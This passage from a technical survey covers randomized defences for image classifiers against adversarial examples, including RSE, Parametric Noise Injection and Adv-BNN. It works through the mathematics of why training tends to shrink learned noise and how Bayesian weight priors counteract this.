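In a smaller experiment, the image was one pixel smaller than the frame, which allows only four positions. C&W images fitted to three of the positions left 70.2% accuracy on the fourth. C&W keeps its changes small, so these images probably sit just across the decision boundary, where a one-pixel shift can undo them. FGSM images, which use the full permitted change, again carried over well, with 34.5% accuracy on the three positions and 38.8% on the fourth. Four patterns therefore gave about as much protection as 12,528. Stretching the image by one pixel disturbed FGSM more than shifting it did, which suggests that resampling the pixels changes the gradient more than moving them does.

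BaRT's transformations differ far more from one another, and so do its gradients. One PGD attack on BaRT with ten transformations averaged each gradient over 40 draws. The gradients at successive steps had a mean absolute cosine similarity of 0.016, compared with 0.283 for the network without transformations. The designers concluded that no single change to an image can work against so many combinations. But the expected value for two random directions in an image of 224 by 224 pixels is only about 0.002, so the gradients still shared some direction, and 40 draws may have been too few to find it.

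### Pruning inside the network

Stochastic activation pruning, from Dhillon and colleagues, randomizes the outputs of each layer, known as activations. If a layer produces $h_1, \dots, h_a$, the defence draws $r$ of them with replacement, choosing each with probability

$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}.$$

It sets every activation that it never drew to zero and scales up the others:

$$\tilde h_j = \frac{h_j}{1 - (1-p_j)^r}.$$

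The denominator is the probability of drawing $h_j$ at least once, so over many passes each activation keeps its original average.

In a layer with 1,000 activations and $r = 1{,}000$, an activation of average size survives 63% of the time, and one ten times larger almost always survives. An activation a tenth of the average size survives less than 10% of the time, and the defence multiplies it by about 10.5 when it does. The noise therefore depends on the image and mostly affects weak activations.

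The designer sets $r$, usually as a percentage of the layer's size. At 100%, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.8% to 83.3%, with no retraining and with outputs averaged over several passes. Dhillon and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the weights or the activations of the same trained network, and neither made it more robust. This fits RSE's need for training with noise. They did not explain why pruning would work when Gaussian noise did not. Part of the reason may be that their attack on the pruned network was weak, since adversarial images made for the unpruned network fooled the pruned one more often than that attack did.

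Dropout is similar, but it ignores the size of the activations. Dhillon and colleagues found that it added little robustness even when they used it in both training and prediction. They suspected that dropout training makes the network compute nearly the same function whichever activations are missing. Wang and colleagues nevertheless built a defence on it called defensive dropout, which allows different dropout rates in training and prediction, as *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) explains.

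### Adding noise and then removing it

DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues proposed in 2022, puts a diffusion model in front of the classifier. A diffusion model is a network trained to generate images by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. DiffPure first adds noise to the input,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\; r, \qquad r \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

and then runs the diffusion model's denoising steps to recover a clean image for the classifier. Here $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. The denoising steps also draw random values, so two runs on one input produce slightly different images.

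The main parameter to set by hand in DiffPure is $t$. It must be large enough to remove the adversarial change, but not so large that the noise wipes out details that identify the object, because the diffusion model may then fill in the wrong ones. The classifier doesn't need retraining, but DiffPure does need a diffusion model trained on similar images. Each prediction takes many passes through the diffusion model and one through the classifier. Randomized smoothing also adds Gaussian noise to the input, but it takes a vote over many noisy copies to prove a safe radius.

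### Averaging over shifts

A more recent design keeps the averaging but does not need random draws. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, shift the image by up to $d$ pixels in each direction and run every shifted copy through the first part of the network. They then shift the resulting features back into line and average them:

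$$\hat\phi(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\, \phi(g_i x), \qquad N = (2d+1)^2.$$

Here $g_i$ shifts the image, $\phi$ is the first part of the network and $A_i$ undoes the shift. The rest of the network runs once, on the average of the realigned outputs. The designer chooses $d$ and the layer at which to average, and the network needs no retraining. The method permits random shifts, but the version that Lao and colleagues tested uses all 9, 25 or 49 shifts, so it is deterministic despite its name.

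The argument for it is that an adversarial change disturbs the features differently under each shift, so averaging partly cancels the disturbances. If they were uncorrelated, averaging 49 of them would shrink their typical size to a seventh. Lao and colleagues measured average correlations between 0.09 and 0.41 in the layers of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. Averaging $N$ equally large disturbances with correlation $\rho$ multiplies their typical size by $\sqrt{(1+(N-1)\rho)/N}$. At $\rho = 0.36$, the value in the last layer, averaging 49 of them shrinks their typical size only to about 0.61 of the original, rather than a seventh.

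The defence still helped when the attacker knew about the shifts. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had 46.4% robust accuracy against PGD with 100 steps. The defence raised this to 55.2% when the attack ignored the shifts and to 52.4% when the attack followed the gradient through all of them. Randomness cannot explain the six-point gain against the second attack, because the defence was deterministic. Lao and colleagues also count the attack's memory use as an advantage of the defence, but the 10.6 GB they report for one ImageNet image fits on a high-end consumer graphics card.

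### Randomness only during training

Other methods use noise during training and then make deterministic predictions. In *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a graphics card running below its normal voltage, which causes random arithmetic errors. The trained networks run at normal voltage, so the same image always gets the same answer and the same gradient. Earlier defences based on low voltage introduced errors at inference, usually by simulating them in software.

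In tests with PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks trained at low voltage were more robust than matched networks trained at normal voltage, though the gain was smaller for MobileNetV3, the deepest of the three designs. Any gain must come from the weights, as with Liu and colleagues' network that had noise only in training. The cause is still uncertain. Nearly all the errors fell in the digits that set a number's fine precision, and they barely changed the accuracy of a network that was already trained. Omidi and colleagues suggest that millions of such errors together act as a form of regularisation over the course of training.

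### The designs compared

| Design | Where the randomness enters | Set by hand | Retraining | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSE | Before every convolution | Noise strength on the pixels and in the inner layers | Yes, with the noise | About 10 to 50, averaged |
| Resizing and padding | Image | Range of sizes, frame size | No | 1 (30 in the competition version) |
| Random cropping | Image | Crop size, number of crops | No; ordinary training already includes crops | 30, averaged |
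| Total variation minimisation | Choice of pixel values to keep | Drop probability, $\lambda$ | Optional, but helps | 1 |
| Quilting | Choice of replacement patches, if $K > 1$ | Patch size, database, $K$ | Optional, but helps | 1 |
| BaRT | Image | Pool of transformations, their ranges, number applied | Fine-tuning | 1 |
| Mixup Inference | Choice of images to blend in | $\lambda$, number and class of the images | Yes, with mixup | Several, averaged |
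| Stochastic activation pruning | Activations in each layer | Number of samples $r$ | No | Several, averaged |
| DiffPure | Image, then the denoising steps | Noise level $t$ | Not of the classifier; needs a diffusion model | 1, after many denoising steps |
| Stochastic resonance | Nowhere in the tested version | Largest shift $d$, layer | No | 9, 25 or 49 through the first part of the network, 1 through the rest |

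## Setting the noise level, and why gradient descent would remove it

In a fixed-noise defence, a person has to set the strength of the noise. In RSE, they choose the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the noise added to the pixels and to the inner layers.

### Choosing the strength by hand

Liu and colleagues chose RSE's noise level by trial. They trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with four pairs of noise levels, the first for the pixels and the second for all the inner layers: (0, 0), (0.05, 0.02), (0.1, 0.05) and (0.2, 0.1), with images scaled from 0 to 1. They ran the C&W attack on each network over a range of strengths. More noise gave higher accuracy under strong attacks but lower accuracy under very weak ones, where the attack's constant $c$ was about 0.01 or less. They chose (0.2, 0.1) and wrote that they used it in every experiment, although their list of settings gives 0.1 on the pixels for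 the ResNeXt network.

The designer trades accuracy on ordinary images for accuracy under attack. Weak noise barely changes the network, while strong noise hides details that the classifier needs, whether or not anyone is attacking. The best noise level depends on how strong and how frequent the attacks will be, and the training data contain no information about either.

A good setting for one dataset may not suit another. Dziedzic and Krishnan used Liu and colleagues' values for CIFAR-10 but lowered them to 0.08 on the pixels and 0.07 in the inner layers for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. When they combined the noise with adversarial training, they used 0.1 everywhere for CIFAR-10. To guide their choices, they measured the standard deviation of the values entering each convolution, since noise of 0.1 is mild if that deviation is 1 but severe if it is 0.1.

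The strength of a given noise level also depends on how the images are scaled. Many programs rescale images to a standard deviation of 1 before the first convolution. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1, so noise of 0.2 added after rescaling is only about a quarter as strong as RSE's.

Liu and colleagues varied two noise strengths and always raised them together, so they tried 4 of the 16 possible combinations. Choosing separately among four strengths for each of VGG16's thirteen noise layers would give $4^{13}$ combinations, or about 67 million. Each would need its own training run, because a network has to train with the noise it will use at inference. Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, called manual tuning of every layer impractical and proposed learning the strengths instead.

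### What training would do to the strength

RSE's training updates only the weights and holds $\sigma$ constant, even though less noise might lower the loss.

A designer could easily make $\sigma$ a parameter. The output of a noise layer is

$$\tilde h = h + \sigma e, \qquad e \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

and once the program has drawn $e$, this is a linear function of $\sigma$ with derivative $e$. Backpropagation already computes the gradient of the loss at $\tilde h$. Multiplying that gradient by $e$, number by number, and adding up the products gives the derivative with respect to $\sigma$ at almost no extra cost.

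Whether $\sigma$ then rises or falls depends on the average of this derivative over the noise. As before, let $\ell(r)$ be the loss on one image as a function of the noise $r = \sigma e$. The derivative of the average loss is

$$\frac{d}{d\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}_e\big[\ell(\sigma e)\big] = \mathbb{E}_e\Big[\sum_i e_i\, \partial_i \ell(\sigma e)\Big].$$

The right-hand side simplifies through integration by parts. The standard normal density $\varphi$ satisfies $\varphi'(t) = -t\,\varphi(t)$, so for any smooth function $u$ that does not grow too fast,

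$$\int t\, u(t)\, \varphi(t)\, dt = \int u'(t)\, \varphi(t)\, dt.$$

Multiplying $u$ by a Gaussian variable and averaging therefore gives the same result as averaging the derivative of $u$. Here $u$ is $\partial_i \ell(\sigma e)$, whose derivative with respect to $e_i$ is $\sigma\, \partial_i^2 \ell(\sigma e)$. Summing over $i$ gives

$$\frac{d}{d\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}_e\big[\ell(\sigma e)\big] = \sigma\, \mathbb{E}_e\big[\mathrm{Tr}\, H(\sigma e)\big],$$

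where $H$ is again the Hessian of the loss. With a separate strength for each layer, the same equation holds for each one, using that layer's part of $H$.

This result is exact at any noise strength, unlike the small-noise expansion that shows how noise penalises curvature. In networks of rectified linear units, the kinks count as curvature. If the average trace is positive, the derivative has the same sign as $\sigma$, so gradient descent moves $\sigma$ towards zero.

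With cross-entropy loss, the trace is usually positive on training images, because its Gauss-Newton part is never negative and the remaining part tends to average out once the network fits the data well. The trace can be negative, mainly on images the network gets wrong, and gradient descent would increase the noise in those cases.

Noise makes the training images harder to classify, and it helps only when someone attacks the network, which never happens during ordinary training. A person who tunes $\sigma$ by hand can check accuracy under attack, but the ordinary loss measures only how well the network classifies the training images, so gradient descent on that loss would remove the noise. The same problem arises with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. If the strength of that penalty were trained to minimise the penalised loss, it would go to zero.

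### How fast the noise disappears

Suppose a classifier has two classes and the noise falls directly on the correct class's lead $m$ in raw score. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and its second derivative is $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability of the correct class. At a lead of 2, $q = 0.881$ and the curvature is $0.881 \times 0.119 = 0.105$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and fairly small noise, each step changes the strength on average to

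$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma - 0.1 \times 0.105\,\sigma = 0.9895\,\sigma.$$

A tenfold fall in $\sigma$ takes $\ln 10 / 0.01055 \approx 218$ steps. With batches of 128, one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 391 steps, so $\sigma$ would fall by more than a factor of ten in the first pass.

The noise level falls more slowly as the network becomes more confident. At a lead of 5, the curvature is 0.0066, and the same tenfold fall takes about 3,500 steps. In a real network, the curvature also depends on how strongly a layer's noise affects the lead. Doubling that effect makes the curvature four times as large.

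Training also only estimates the average derivative, using a limited number of draws. In the example at a lead of 2, with 128 independent draws per step, $\sigma$ would end up fluctuating around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.007. Training can therefore produce a noise strength of a few thousandths even when the loss is lowest without noise. The sign of $\sigma$ doesn't matter, because Gaussian noise is symmetric.

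### Parametric Noise Injection

Rakin, He and Fan tested learned noise strengths directly. Their method, Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), adds noise to the weights, the activations or the input. If $v_i$ is one number in the chosen group, PNI replaces it with

$$\tilde v_i = v_i + \alpha\, \eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2), \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (v_i - \mu)^2}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the group's $N$ numbers and $s$ is their standard deviation. Each layer has its own learned coefficient $\alpha$. A value of 0.25 means the noise is a quarter as large as the spread of the numbers it is added to. The network draws fresh noise for every pass, in both training and prediction.

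The 2018 preprint omits the square in the formula for $s$. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the formula as printed would give no noise. The conference version, by He, Rakin and Fan (2019), also titled *Parametric Noise Injection*, drops the formula and describes $s$ as the standard deviation.

The gradient for $\alpha$ has the same form as the one for $\sigma$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde v_i}\, \eta_i,$$

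and its average over the noise is $\alpha s^2$ times the average trace of the second derivatives with respect to the noisy numbers. Gradient descent with momentum updates $\alpha$ along with the weights. He and colleagues applied no weight decay to $\alpha$, because weight decay tends to pull the coefficient to zero. This makes their experiment more informative, since any remaining fall has to come from the loss.

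They added noise to the weights of ResNet-20, a 20-layer network whose shortcut connections let values skip past pairs of layers, and trained it on CIFAR-10 in three ways. The noise was always on during training, and all noise coefficients started at 0.25. Ordinary training used only unmodified images. Both forms of adversarial training gave equal weight in the loss to unmodified images and to adversarial images made with PGD. One form made the adversarial images with the network's noise switched off, and the other made them with it on.

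The table gives the final coefficient for every layer and the accuracy of each network. In the layer names, Conv2.3 is the fourth convolution in the second of three stages, and FC is the final layer, which produces the class scores. The PGD attack took seven steps, and both attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

| Layer | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, noise on during the attack | Adversarial training, noise off during the attack |
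|---|---|---|---|
| Conv0 | 0.003 | 0.146 | 0.004 |
| Conv1.0 | 0.002 | 0.081 | 0.005 |
| Conv1.1 | 0.004 | 0.049 | 0.004 |
| Conv1.2 | 0.002 | 0.097 | 0.001 |
| Conv1.3 | 0.004 | 0.771 | 5.856 |
| Conv1.4 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Conv1.5 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Conv2.0 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| Conv2.1 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Conv2.2 | 0.004 | 0.030 | 0.003 |
| Conv2.3 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
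| Conv2.4 | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.001 |
| Conv2.5 | 0.002 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| Conv3.0 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Conv3.1 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Conv3.2 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Conv3.3 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Conv3.4 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Conv3.5 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| FC | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Clean accuracy | 92.11% | 84.89% | 71.00% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 0.00% | 45.94% | 18.11% |
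| Accuracy under FGSM | 14.08% | 54.48% | 26.34% |

Ordinary training removed nearly all the noise. Every coefficient ended between 0.001 and 0.009, 28 to 250 times smaller than its starting value. The network was then no more robust than an undefended one. For ResNet-20 without a defence, Rakin and colleagues report 92.1% clean accuracy, 0.0% under PGD and 14.1% under FGSM, which match the table after rounding. He and colleagues also attribute the loss of noise to the optimiser, which they say tends to make the weights noise-free and so overfit the training data.

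Adversarial training with the noise on during the attack kept substantial noise in the first five layers. Four of those five noise coefficients still fell, and Conv1.3 was the only one of all twenty to end above 0.25. Twelve of the other fifteen ended at 0.008 or less.

When the noise was off during the attack, the coefficient for Conv1.3 rose to 5.856 and the others fell almost to zero. He et al. say this value had not converged, probably because of exploding gradients. Clean accuracy dropped to 71%, so the large coefficient indicates failed training rather than useful noise.

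Adversarial training without PNI gave the same network 83.84% clean accuracy and 39.14% accuracy under PGD. PNI raised accuracy under PGD by 6.8 percentage points without lowering clean accuracy. Adding noise to the weights also gave higher accuracy under PGD than adding it to the input (43.25%) or the activations (about 43.7%).

He, Rakin and Fan (2019), in *CVPR 2019 PNI*, the page that accompanies their code, also tried using more coefficients, either one per channel (one for each filter's weights) or one per individual weight. Accuracy under PGD rose to 48.40% with one per channel and 49.07% with one per weight. Clean accuracy was 85.17% with one per channel but only 80.69% with one per weight.

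He and colleagues expected training to find a moderate noise level, because too much noise would hurt accuracy and too little would no longer prevent overfitting. But excess noise raises the training loss immediately, whereas overfitting mostly shows up on new images, which the training loss does not measure. Under ordinary training, the gradient therefore pushes the noise down with nothing to balance it, and the coefficients in the first column fell accordingly.

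### Adding a reward for noise

Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Learn2Perturb*, concluded that a standard loss drives learned noise towards zero. They also argued that adversarial training only partly solves the problem, since PNI's coefficients keep falling. Their method puts noise after each convolution, with a separate strength $\theta$ for every number in the output, and adds a term to the loss that rewards noise:

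$$L(W, \theta) + \gamma\, g(\theta), \qquad g(\theta) = -\frac{\sqrt{\theta}}{\tau}.$$

Here $W$ stands for the weights, and the designer sets $\gamma$. The number $\tau$ comes from a harmonic series and grows slowly during training, so the reward weakens. The designer also sets a minimum noise strength, and the program raises any value below it. Training updates the weights with the noise strengths held fixed, then updates the strengths with the weights held fixed.

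The derivative of the loss gives a rough idea of where the noise settles. If one strength has an average curvature $T$, the loss pushes it down by $\theta T$ and the reward pushes it up by $\gamma / (2\tau\sqrt{\theta})$. They balance at

$$\theta^* = \left(\frac{\gamma}{2\tau T}\right)^{2/3}.$$

Doubling $\gamma$ raises this balance point by about 59% if the curvature stays the same. The designer no longer sets each noise strength directly, but the choice of $\gamma$ still has a large effect on how much noise the network has. Learning mainly affects how that noise is distributed, with more of it added where the loss is less sensitive.

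Jeddi and colleagues tested how much this distribution matters with a variant in which only the reward, not the classification loss, updated the noise strengths. On an 18-layer network, the full method scored 85.3% on clean images and 56.1% under PGD, compared with 82.5% and 53.3% for the variant. An adversarially trained network without noise scored 85.5% and 43.9%. The variant therefore achieved most of the gain under PGD without using the loss to set the noise, although using the loss did help the network keep its clean accuracy.

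Dziedzic and Krishnan tried to train RSE's noise levels the way PNI does. The levels usually fell too far and the network became much less robust, so the problem also affects noise on activations. They pointed out that PNI still needs manual tuning, because someone has to choose how much the loss weights clean and adversarial images. Bayesian networks, which learn distributions over their weights, counter the collapse in noise with a KL penalty for moving away from a preset distribution.

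### A case where the noise did not vanish

Training does not shrink learned noise to zero under every loss. *May the Noise be with you* (Arous, López-Lopera and colleagues, 2023) trained the small network LeNet-5 with a learnable $\sigma$ and no adversarial examples, and $\sigma$ fell from 1.9 to 0.7. Adding an explicit reward for noise made little difference, with $\sigma$ ending at 0.79.

Their loss was not cross-entropy. It combined the squared error of the average outputs with a term that rewards a high probability that the correct class $k$ beats each rival $i$:

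$$\Pr(Y_k > Y_i) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_k - \mu_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2 + \sigma_i^2}}\right).$$

In this formula, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with a class subscript are the mean and standard deviation of that class's noisy output. Noise lowers this probability when the correct class is ahead on average and raises it when the correct class is behind. A network that gets some images wrong can therefore lower its loss by keeping some noise. Cross-entropy, however, is convex in the scores, so adding zero-mean noise directly to them can never lower its average, even on an image the network gets wrong.

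The experiment is weak evidence that learned noise survives more generally. Arous and colleagues report results for only one network and one starting value. Their paper's expanded form of the loss also swaps the two means, which would reward noise on correctly classified images. If their program contains the same mistake, that could explain why the noise survived.

### Outgrowing noise of fixed strength

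Training can still weaken the noise's effect when $\sigma$ is constant, because it can make the activations larger. If the input to a rectified linear unit is ten times larger, so is its output. One could therefore multiply the weights of the first convolution by ten, divide those of the final layer by ten, and scale the biases to match, without changing the scores of a noise-free network of such units. With RSE, the inner noise would still have a standard deviation of 0.1, but the activations around it would be ten times larger, so the noise would be a tenth as strong relative to them.

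The loss pushes the weights in this direction for the same reason that it pushes down a learnable $\sigma$. If the activations grow by a factor of $k$, the effective strength is $\sigma/k$, and for small noise the average loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dk}\,\mathbb{E}[\ell] \approx -\frac{\sigma^2\, T}{k^3},$$

where $T$ is the average trace at $k = 1$. Gradient descent therefore increases $k$, but the push weakens quickly as $k$ grows. With the curvature and learning rate from the worked example and $\sigma = 0.1$, halving the effective noise this way takes about 36,000 steps, or roughly 91 passes through CIFAR-10. Learning $\sigma$ directly would halve it in 66 steps. A real network can change many weights at once and may have much larger curvature, so the comparison only suggests that this route is slower. Weight decay also works against it by penalising large weights.

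The network cannot make the pixel noise relatively smaller in this way, because pixel values stay between 0 and 1 and the noise is added before any weight can enlarge them. Only the first of RSE's two settings, 0.2 on the pixels and 0.1 in the inner layers, therefore guarantees a fixed amount of noise relative to the values it is added to. After training, Dziedzic and Krishnan's comparison of noise strength with the spread of a layer's values can also show whether the activations have grown.

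PNI scales the noise with the standard deviation of the values it disturbs, so if those values become ten times larger, so does the noise. This prevents the network from making the noise negligible by scaling up its values. If a designer kept this scaling but set $\alpha$ by hand, the network couldn't remove the noise by lowering the coefficient either.

### Noise that learns to spoil a weak attack

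The large coefficients may have survived adversarial training partly because the noise interfered with the particular PGD attack used in training, so they may not be the best ones for resisting a strong attack. This is an inference from how the gradient works, and He and colleagues did not test it directly.

Adversarial training creates an adversarial image, then holds it fixed while updating the weights and $\alpha$. The formula for the average gradient still applies, but the curvature is now measured at the adversarial image. A wrong prediction does not by itself make that curvature negative. In the two-class example, the curvature is 0.105 at a lead of −2, the same as at a lead of 2. Noise lowers the loss only if the network's scores curve in a way that makes the curvature of the loss negative.

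An attack makes such bending more likely because it searches for an image on which the correct class's lead is as low as possible. Around a low point, the lead rises in most directions, so random noise on the image tends to raise it. Noise on the weights can have a similar effect if the attack has fitted the image too closely to the weights it used. In either case, gradient descent could keep or increase the noise because the noise counteracts the attack.

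Extra noise is likely to stop an adversarial image from fooling the model if PGD fitted the image to only a few noise draws. It should help less against EOT, which averages the gradient over many draws. Noise strengths learned against PGD could therefore be too high, or be concentrated in the wrong layers, for defending against EOT.

PNI's results don't settle the question. With the noise off during the attack, PGD fits its images to a network without noise, which should make the noise even more likely to disrupt them. That could explain why Conv1.3's coefficient rose to 5.856, but not why the other nineteen collapsed. Exploding gradients alone could also have caused the rise. A better test would train PNI against an attack that averages over many noise draws and check whether the early layers still keep their noise.

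Setting the strength by hand carries a similar risk. If a designer compares several values of $\sigma$ using an attack that is ineffective against randomness, stronger noise will look more robust than it is. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by using a version of C&W that accounts for the randomization, but testing with a stronger attack might still lead to values other than the 0.2 and 0.1 they chose.

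## Learning the randomness in the weights instead

Gradient descent on the ordinary loss shrinks learned noise, so a method that learns its noise needs some way to counteract this. The loss used to train Bayesian neural networks already does so. These networks also put the noise in the weights rather than in the values that pass through the network.

### A distribution for every weight

Ordinary training returns one number for each weight, although many other settings would fit the training images about equally well. A Bayesian neural network keeps track of this uncertainty. The designer starts with a prior $p(w)$, a distribution that describes which weights are plausible before training. Bayes' rule combines it with the training data $D$ to give the posterior,

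$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)},$$

which assigns more probability to weights that classify the training images well. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, because $p(D)$ is an average over every possible setting of the weights.

Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. The usual family gives each weight its own Gaussian, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Drawing a value for every weight gives one network, and each new draw gives a slightly different one. To classify an image, the program averages the class probabilities over several draws, as RSE does.

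Closeness here means a small KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(w) - \log p(w)]$, which is zero only when the two distributions agree. Let $q$ be the Gaussian approximation. Substituting Bayes' rule gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w \mid D)\big) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[-\log p(D \mid w)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w)\big) + \log p(D).$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, so training only needs to minimise the other two. One is the classification loss averaged over draws, which RSE also minimises, though it adds its noise in a different place. The other is a penalty for moving away from the prior, which has no equivalent in RSE.

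### Adv-BNN step by step

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *ADV-BNN*, combined a Bayesian network with adversarial training. Two of them had also worked on RSE. Their method, Adv-BNN, writes each draw of the weights as

$$w = \mu + \exp(s) \odot e, \qquad e \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies number by number. Training updates $\mu$ and $s$ for every weight. The exponential keeps the spread $\sigma_i = \exp(s_i)$ positive whatever value $s_i$ takes.

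The prior is a Gaussian with mean zero and the same spread $s_0$ for every weight. With this choice the KL penalty has an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_i \left[ \log\frac{s_0}{\sigma_i} + \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2}{2 s_0^2} - \frac{1}{2} \right].$$

The full loss for $N$ training images is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p\big(y_i \mid x_i^{\text{adv}}, w\big) \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{N}\,\mathrm{KL}, \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

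(This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the noise coefficient in PNI.) One training step goes as follows:

1. Run PGD on the images for ten steps. Each step uses a fresh draw of the weights, so the change has to raise the loss on many draws and not just on one.
2. Hold the resulting adversarial images fixed, draw the weights once more and compute the classification loss.
3. Add the KL penalty, which needs no sampling, and update $\mu$ and $s$ by gradient descent.

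Bayes' rule corresponds to $\alpha = 1$ with unmodified images. Liu, Li and colleagues introduced smaller values because the full penalty can be too strong for a small dataset or a large network. They used $\alpha = 1$ and $s_0 = 0.05$ for CIFAR-10, and $\alpha = 1/50$ and $s_0 = 0.15$ for two datasets with fewer training images, STL-10 and a 143-class subset of ImageNet. They say they did not tune these settings very hard.

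They expected random weights and adversarial training to complement each other. To first order, adversarial training penalises the slope of the loss around each training image, but on CIFAR-10 the slope stays large around test images. They hoped random weights would help there. They also trained a Bayesian network, whose weights are random, without adversarial images, and it was no more robust than an undefended network.

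### What differs from RSE

RSE adds fixed random noise to the values entering the filters. Adv-BNN adds noise to the filters themselves and learns it by training two numbers per weight. Adv-BNN also trains on adversarial images, which RSE as originally proposed does not, so comparing the two cannot show that any improvement comes from learning the noise.

The location matters in its own right. RSE gives every number in a layer a separate error, whereas an error in one of Adv-BNN's filters recurs at every position in the image. If a filter with weights $w_j$ meets inputs $h_j$, the noise in that one output has standard deviation

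$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \sigma_j^2 h_j^2}.$$

The noise thus grows in proportion to the activations, so the network cannot weaken it by making the activations larger, as a network with RSE can with its inner noise. Increasing the means $\mu_j$ would still make the noise relatively smaller, but the KL penalty discourages this.

Noise in the weights can also be set by hand. Dhillon and colleagues tried adding Gaussian noise to the weights of a trained network, and also tried multiplying each weight by a random factor with mean 1 and a standard deviation they chose. Neither method gave any robustness, though they did not retrain the network with the noise.

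### Why the spread does not vanish

The term $\log(s_0/\sigma_i)$ grows without limit as $\sigma_i$ approaches zero, so removing the noise completely would make the penalty infinite. A model with a single weight illustrates the spread that training produces.

Suppose the average classification loss has curvature $h$ in this weight. A spread of $\sigma$ then adds about $h\sigma^2/2$ to it. (*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, from 2026, gives a related limit that does not need small noise: the paper bounds the change in average loss by half the largest curvature times the variance of the network's output.) Leaving out everything that does not depend on $\sigma$, training minimises

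$$\frac{h\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{\alpha}{N}\left( -\log\sigma + \frac{\sigma^2}{2 s_0^2} \right).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$h\sigma + \frac{\alpha\,\sigma}{N s_0^2} = \frac{\alpha}{N\sigma}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N h/\alpha + 1/s_0^2}.$$

For CIFAR-10, $N = 50{,}000$. With $s_0 = 0.05$ and an assumed curvature of $h = 0.01$, setting $\alpha = 1$ gives a denominator of $500 + 400 = 900$ and a spread of 0.033. Setting $\alpha = 0.02$ gives a denominator of $25{,}000 + 400 = 25{,}400$ and a spread of 0.006. Without the KL penalty, the spread would go to zero.

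These numbers only illustrate the balance. Liu, Li and colleagues never paired $\alpha = 0.02$ with $s_0 = 0.05$, and a real network has millions of weights whose curvatures differ, interact and change during training. Their settings for the ImageNet subset, which has 18,073 training images, would give a spread of about 0.010 at the same curvature.

The prior spread $s_0$ makes little difference for a weight that the data constrain strongly, because $1/s_0^2$ is then small next to $Nh/\alpha$. In the first example, tripling $s_0$ to 0.15 raises the spread only from 0.033 to 0.043. This may be why Liu, Li and colleagues describe the method as not sensitive to $s_0$. For a weight that barely affects the loss, $h$ is close to zero and the spread is close to $s_0$, whatever the value of $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $s_0 = 0.05$, $1/s_0^2$ and $Nh/\alpha$ are equal when the curvature $h$ is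 0.008.

Training learns how to divide the noise among the weights, giving less to those with high curvature. But a person still sets the overall level through $s_0$ and $\alpha$, so the noise is only partly learned. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) sets the prior spread to 1 for every weight, twenty times Adv-BNN's value for CIFAR-10. In the model above, that raises the spread from 0.033 to 0.045 where $h = 0.01$, and from 0.05 to 1 where the curvature is zero.

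The balance is not chosen for robustness either. With a hundred times as many training images, the spread in the first example would fall from 0.033 to 0.004, because more data leave less uncertainty about the weights, but an attacker would be no less dangerous. Keeping the noise constant would require raising $\alpha$ above 1, outside the range that Adv-BNN allows.

The starting value of the spread, which can be set in the published code, can matter too. The KL penalty changes $s$ by a tiny constant amount per step, $\alpha/N$ times the learning rate. With $\alpha = 1$, a learning rate of 0.1 and no momentum, a spread near its balance point takes about 640 passes through CIFAR-10 to close 63% of the remaining gap. Momentum of 0.9 cuts this to about 64 passes, but lowering $\alpha$ to 0.02 makes it fifty times longer. A spread that starts far too high falls quickly because the classification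 loss pushes it down hard, but one that starts too low may still be too low when training ends.

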